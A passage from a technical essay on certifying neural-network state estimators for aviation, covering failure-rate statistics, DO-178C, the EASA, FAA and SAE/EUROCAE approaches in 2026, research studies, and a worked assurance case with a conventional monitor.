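The 3/n limit used in earlier sections follows from the chance of n independent trials without a failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each trial fails with probability p. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Demonstrating a target of one in a billion per hour therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could demonstrate the target for major failures in one year, but would need a century for hazardous failures and ten thousand years for catastrophic ones. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 3 billion hours to 4.7 billion.

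Testers can save time by injecting sensor faults instead of waiting for them, and they save more when the fault is rare. Common faults are the easiest to collect data on, but the estimator must handle them more reliably because it faces them more often. IATA recorded 57.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025. If flights last two hours on average, that is one loss every 35 hours. To keep catastrophic failures from this cause below one in a billion per hour, the estimator may fail in at most one of 29 million losses, and demonstrating this takes 86 million injected losses without a failure. For a gyroscope fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours, the same demonstration would take only 30,000 injected faults.

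For major failures, 8,600 staged GPS losses would be enough. Testing alone is therefore realistic up to about level C, which is also where the current rules for learned systems stop. Simulation can supply more hours, but it includes only the faults and motions its developers modelled.

### How conventional software gets approval

Nobody tests conventional software for 3 billion hours either. Authorities accept it because of how engineers developed it. The main standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. A rule in the filter on the line might go through these steps:

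1. A system requirement states that the estimate must not follow a single wild reading.
2. A software requirement makes this precise. If the innovation exceeds 9 metres, the filter shall skip the correction.
3. A programmer writes the code for this requirement and records the link between them.
4. A tester tries innovations just below and just above 9 metres.
5. A coverage analysis confirms that the tests exercised all the code. If no requirement explains a piece of code, the developer has to remove or justify it.

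Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out that, as part of this work, engineers already evaluate how software handles invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

The safety assessment uses a measured failure rate for a sensor but only an assurance level for software, because the software assurance process doesn't produce a failure probability. A rate of one failure in a billion hours can't be calculated from the level A objectives, and confidence in them rests mainly on decades of service experience.

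### Where the chain breaks for a trained network

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes what goes wrong when the software is a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote it, work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company.

A learned estimator lacks detailed requirements because its behaviour comes from its training data, and no one can trace a requirement to particular weights. Developers also train networks on powerful computers with software unsuited to an aircraft, so the version on board may behave slightly differently. Showing that a network performs well outside its training data is harder than showing that ordinary code handles new inputs.

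Coverage analysis loses its value too. A single test runs every neuron in a network, so it achieves 100% coverage. A stricter rule could require tests that switch each neuron both on and off, but this doesn't help much. The two-neuron network from the section on proofs returns a reading unchanged between 0 and 100 metres. Now double the weight on the reading in both neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 2z), h₂ = max(0, 2z − 100), estimate = h₁ − h₂.

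A reading of −5 switches both neurons off and correctly gives 0. A reading of 120 switches both on and correctly gives 100. The network passes both tests, and together they achieve complete coverage, but it estimates that a vehicle at 50 metres is at 100 metres.

### The rules in late 2026

No authority has a finished, general rule for learned systems on aircraft. EASA is writing its framework first, while the FAA is learning from individual applications. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, is working on a standard that both agencies could use.

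| | EASA | FAA | SAE and EUROCAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | NPA 2025-07 and the AI Concept Paper | AI safety roadmap of 2024 | ARP6983 / ED-324 |
| Status | Proposed rules and guidance | Strategy, with approval case by case | Draft as of June 2026 |
| Learning methods | Supervised offline learning first | Models that stay fixed in operation | Supervised offline learning |
| Criticality | Levels A and B excluded at first | Low levels first, such as D | Levels A and B excluded |

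*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, sets out the agency's progress. NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation, but EASA's September paper lists only the first.

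EASA's Concept Paper is guidance for companies that want approval before the rules are complete. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 for comment until 12 August. This issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "Level 3" applications (EASA, 2026, *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment*).

These AI levels describe the human's role and are separate from the letters A to E, which describe the severity of a failure. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention. A drone whose learned estimator feeds an AI controller would be Level 3 if nobody supervised it. EASA's guidance for that level is still a draft.

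Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially not accept learned components at assurance level A or B. Engineers can normally give a component a lower level than the function it serves if independent components can contain its failures. EASA does not grant a learned component this reduction merely because it belongs to a larger system. So although a certified fallback reduces the calculated risk, it may not be enough for EASA to accept a network in a level A function.

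The FAA uses existing rules as far as possible and settles open points with each applicant in an *issue paper*. Its roadmap starts with "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, and leaves "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation, for later. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a trial because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation, so it needed only level D. The company submitted the network's design, its operating conditions, details of the training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance.

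That network replaced a slower algorithm, which can presumably supply the right answer for any test input. A state estimator has no such reference, so its testers need a more accurate sensor or a simulator to find its errors.

The draft joint standard covers a *machine learning constituent*, meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the standard's first issue leaves out cybersecurity and human factors. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives target dates in June 2027 for the standard's supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning.

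### Data, operating limits and monitoring

EASA wants applicants to show how they selected and labelled their data, and that the data represent the declared operating conditions. Applicants must also measure the model's performance on independent data. Under one objective, EASA asks for a quantified *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs.

A simple bound shows why independent data matter so much. Let M be the number of different networks that training could have produced. If the chosen network makes no failures on n independent examples, its failure probability is, with 95% confidence, at most

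p ≤ (ln M + 3)/n.

For a test set that played no part in training, the network is fixed, so M is 1 and the formula gives 3/n. For the training set, M counts every possible setting of the weights. The compact version of KalmanNet has about 25,000 parameters of 32 bits each, so M is about 2 to the power of 800,000 and ln M is about 554,500. Supporting a failure probability of 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 independent test examples or about 550 million training examples. Tighter bounds exist, but even a small leak from the test set into training can invalidate the test-set calculation.

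The operational design domain has to be specific enough to check the data against. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the domain of the learned part from the planned operation of the whole system, and notes that EASA doesn't prescribe tools or processes for this. For a navigation system, the planned operation might be flights over the Baltic with jamming. The estimator's domain has to describe those conditions in terms of its inputs, such as dropouts of up to twenty steps and a bias of up to 6 metres in one sensor.

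EASA also asks whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect data drift, falling performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The SAE and EUROCAE presentation describes system-level requirements for performance and data quality, and measures to limit unintended behaviour. The FAA settles these details in each issue paper.

A check for inputs outside the stated domain can catch a black camera image, but a 6-metre bias on the line produces readings that look normal. If the domain includes that bias, the check should accept the readings, and the applicant needs evidence that the estimator can handle them. If the domain excludes it, the check should reject the readings but probably can't. Requiring a check for unusual inputs therefore doesn't establish how the estimator behaves when a sensor gives plausible but wrong readings.

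### Three networks on a runway

The most detailed attempt at a level A argument is *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a research study that the FAA sponsored but that doesn't represent FAA policy. It describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. A conventional flight management system combines the three estimates and steers.

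Their argument uses the *Overarching Properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual software standards. A product must have all three:

- **Intent:** its requirements correctly and completely describe what people want it to do.
- **Correctness:** it meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in it that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

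Innocuity is the hardest to show for a network, because engineers can't tell which neurons a requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues instead list every way the network could contribute to a hazard and write a requirement to deal with each one. Their argument depends on the list being complete, which they concede is hard to prove.

One of these requirements is that the training data include all known, non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. This excludes spoofing and unknown variations. The requirement also applies only to the data, so a developer could meet it and still end up with an inaccurate network.

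Another requirement is that the flight management system announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. If the networks make the same mistake, they agree, and the system announces nothing. If each network were wrong in one landing in 1,000, independently of the others, all three would be wrong together in one landing in a billion. But if just 1% of each network's failures had a cause common to all three, they would fail together in one landing in 100,000.

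The study's example network gives some reason to expect common causes. Its training set has about 179,000 simulated images, all from a right-wing camera at one airport. Its squared error is almost six times as large at night as under an overcast sky. A version trained only on afternoon images has an error at night 21 times its afternoon value. Darkness would affect all three cameras at once. If the nose and left-wing cameras used the same network, they would also supply views unlike its training images.

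An input filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the training data. Rejecting an image prevents a wrong estimate but leaves that network with no estimate to provide. The hazard assessment rates both the loss of steering data from all three networks and dangerously misleading data as catastrophic. If rain obscures the view of all three cameras, the aircraft has no guidance without another source, even if the filters work perfectly.

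The study shows how to organise the argument but doesn't supply the evidence. Even if the network had made no serious error on its 26,396 test images and the images were independent, the test would support a claimed failure rate no lower than about one in 8,800 per image. Paul and colleagues say it is an open question how to give a network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates current verification methods and also finds uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence.

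### A network in front of a tracking filter

In a project that ran from July 2020 to May 2021, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software, considered networks combined with classical filters. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on that work. Its example is a network that finds other aircraft in camera images.

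An earlier project by the two organisations produced the *W-shaped process*, which extends conventional development with steps for learning. After setting the requirements, engineers prepare the data, plan the learning process and train the model. They evaluate it on separate test data, transfer it to the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well. They verify independently that they used the data correctly, then test the system against its original requirements.

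The second project returned to three topics from the first: monitoring for unfamiliar inputs, dividing assurance levels between the network and the other components, and integrating the network with filtering and tracking. Cima and colleagues treat the types of error the network makes and the measurement of its uncertainty as part of that integration.

The categories matter because a filter removes some errors and passes on others. For example, a tracker might report an aircraft only after the network detects it in three successive images. If the network falsely detects an aircraft in 1% of images, independently each time, the chance of three false detections in a row is about one in a million. But if an oddly shaped cloud causes a false detection in one image, it will probably do so in the next two as well, and the rate of false reports stays close to 1%. An engineer who knows only the network's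 error rate can't tell which figure belongs in the safety assessment.

A filter for the vehicle's own position has the same problem. As an earlier section showed, correlated errors from a learned position sensor can raise the true variance to 5.6 while the Kalman filter reports 2. The Kalman filter's software is correct in this case, so certifying it wouldn't reveal the error.

### Process or direct evidence

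Engineers disagree about whether approval should rest mainly on how developers built a network or on evidence about the trained network itself. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the draft a "process standard". The Overarching Properties concern the finished product and let the developer choose the evidence.

Supporters of a process standard can point out that no amount of testing can show that the level A target is met, and that conventional software has a good record without being tested to that level. A process also catches mistakes that don't show up in test results, such as including test images in the training set. It gives an authority something to audit, and it fits the standards that aircraft makers already use.

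The objection is that the conventional process works because people can inspect what each step produces. A reviewer can read a line of code and see whether it meets its requirement, but can't do this with 25,000 weights. Careful work can also produce a bad result. Some of Falcon and colleagues' filters misstated their uncertainty, and only a direct comparison with the true errors revealed this.

Direct evidence, such as a test or a proof, holds only for the conditions it covers. Showing that those conditions were the right ones requires a controlled process for requirements and data. The process must also link the evidence to one exact version of the network, since retraining changes the weights.

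Part of the dispute is about whether a network can be treated like conventional software. The SAE and EUROCAE presentation treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so the safety assessment needs no failure rate for it. Paul and colleagues treat an occasional wrong output on a new but ordinary input as normal behaviour that the rest of the system must handle, so the assessment needs a failure rate for the network, as it would for a sensor.

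The second view fits learned estimators better because their errors depend on the readings and occur at a measurable rate that changes when a sensor fails. The process is still necessary, since nobody could trust the measured rate without it. But the main question is how often the estimator errs under each sensor fault, and answering it takes measurements as well as a well-run process. In practice the two views overlap, since EASA asks for performance on independent data and the joint committee describes its own approach as performance-based.

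### An assurance case for one estimator

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. The one below is for the vehicle on a line with three position sensors and a learned estimator. Its main claim is that, in all but at most one in ten million steps, either the position given to the controller is within 30 metres of the vehicle's true position or the vehicle starts to brake.

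At that risk, the protection level of the three-sensor average is 16.2 metres. A conventional monitor compares the learned estimate with the average and gives the controller the average whenever the two differ by more than 13.8 metres. If the sensors disagree too much, or too few of them remain, the vehicle brakes. The last column of the table lists reasons why a claim could be false, which some engineers call *defeaters*.

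| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Fault that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated conditions match those in service | Records of sensor faults and interference | The future resembles the records | A new kind of spoofing |
| The test data represent those conditions | Number of test trips for each fault, kept apart from training | Injected faults behave like real ones | A receiver that gives poor readings before it drops out |
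| The learned estimate is usually accurate | Errors on test trips, separately for each fault | Sensor noise is the same as in the tests | A frozen sensor, if no test included one |
| The program on board matches the tested network | The same inputs run through both | Sensors and computers stay unchanged | A replacement sensor with a different scale |
| The three-sensor average is within 16.2 metres | Protection-level calculation and measured fault rates | Sensors fail independently, at most once in 10,000 steps | One transmitter that spoofs all three |
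| The monitor blocks learned estimates too far from the average | Requirements traced to code, with tests | All three readings arrive on time | Dropout of two sensors, if the monitor keeps using the average |
| The vehicle can brake safely when it loses its position | Braking tests and a time budget | The last accepted position was good | Undetected spoofing followed by jamming |

The vehicle stays safe even if the claim about the network's accuracy is false, because the monitor replaces bad estimates with the average. The vehicle then loses accuracy but stays within 30 metres. The safety case depends mostly on the claims about the average, the monitor and the brakes, and engineers can support all of them with established methods.

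The most vulnerable assumption is that the sensors fail independently. The chance of two separate faults at once already uses 30% of the permitted risk. Even if the other claims use none of the rest, a common cause may make the average misleading at most about once in 14 million steps. Three satellite receivers wouldn't come close to meeting that limit over the Baltic, where interference disrupted more than a quarter of flights in April 2025. The sensors would have to work on different principles, for example a satellite receiver, a radio beacon receiver and a camera.

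The case also requires a conventional position estimate good enough to check the learned one. Without it, the main claim would depend on the network's accuracy alone, and demonstrating that accuracy would take about 30 million independent test steps without a failure for each kind of sensor fault.
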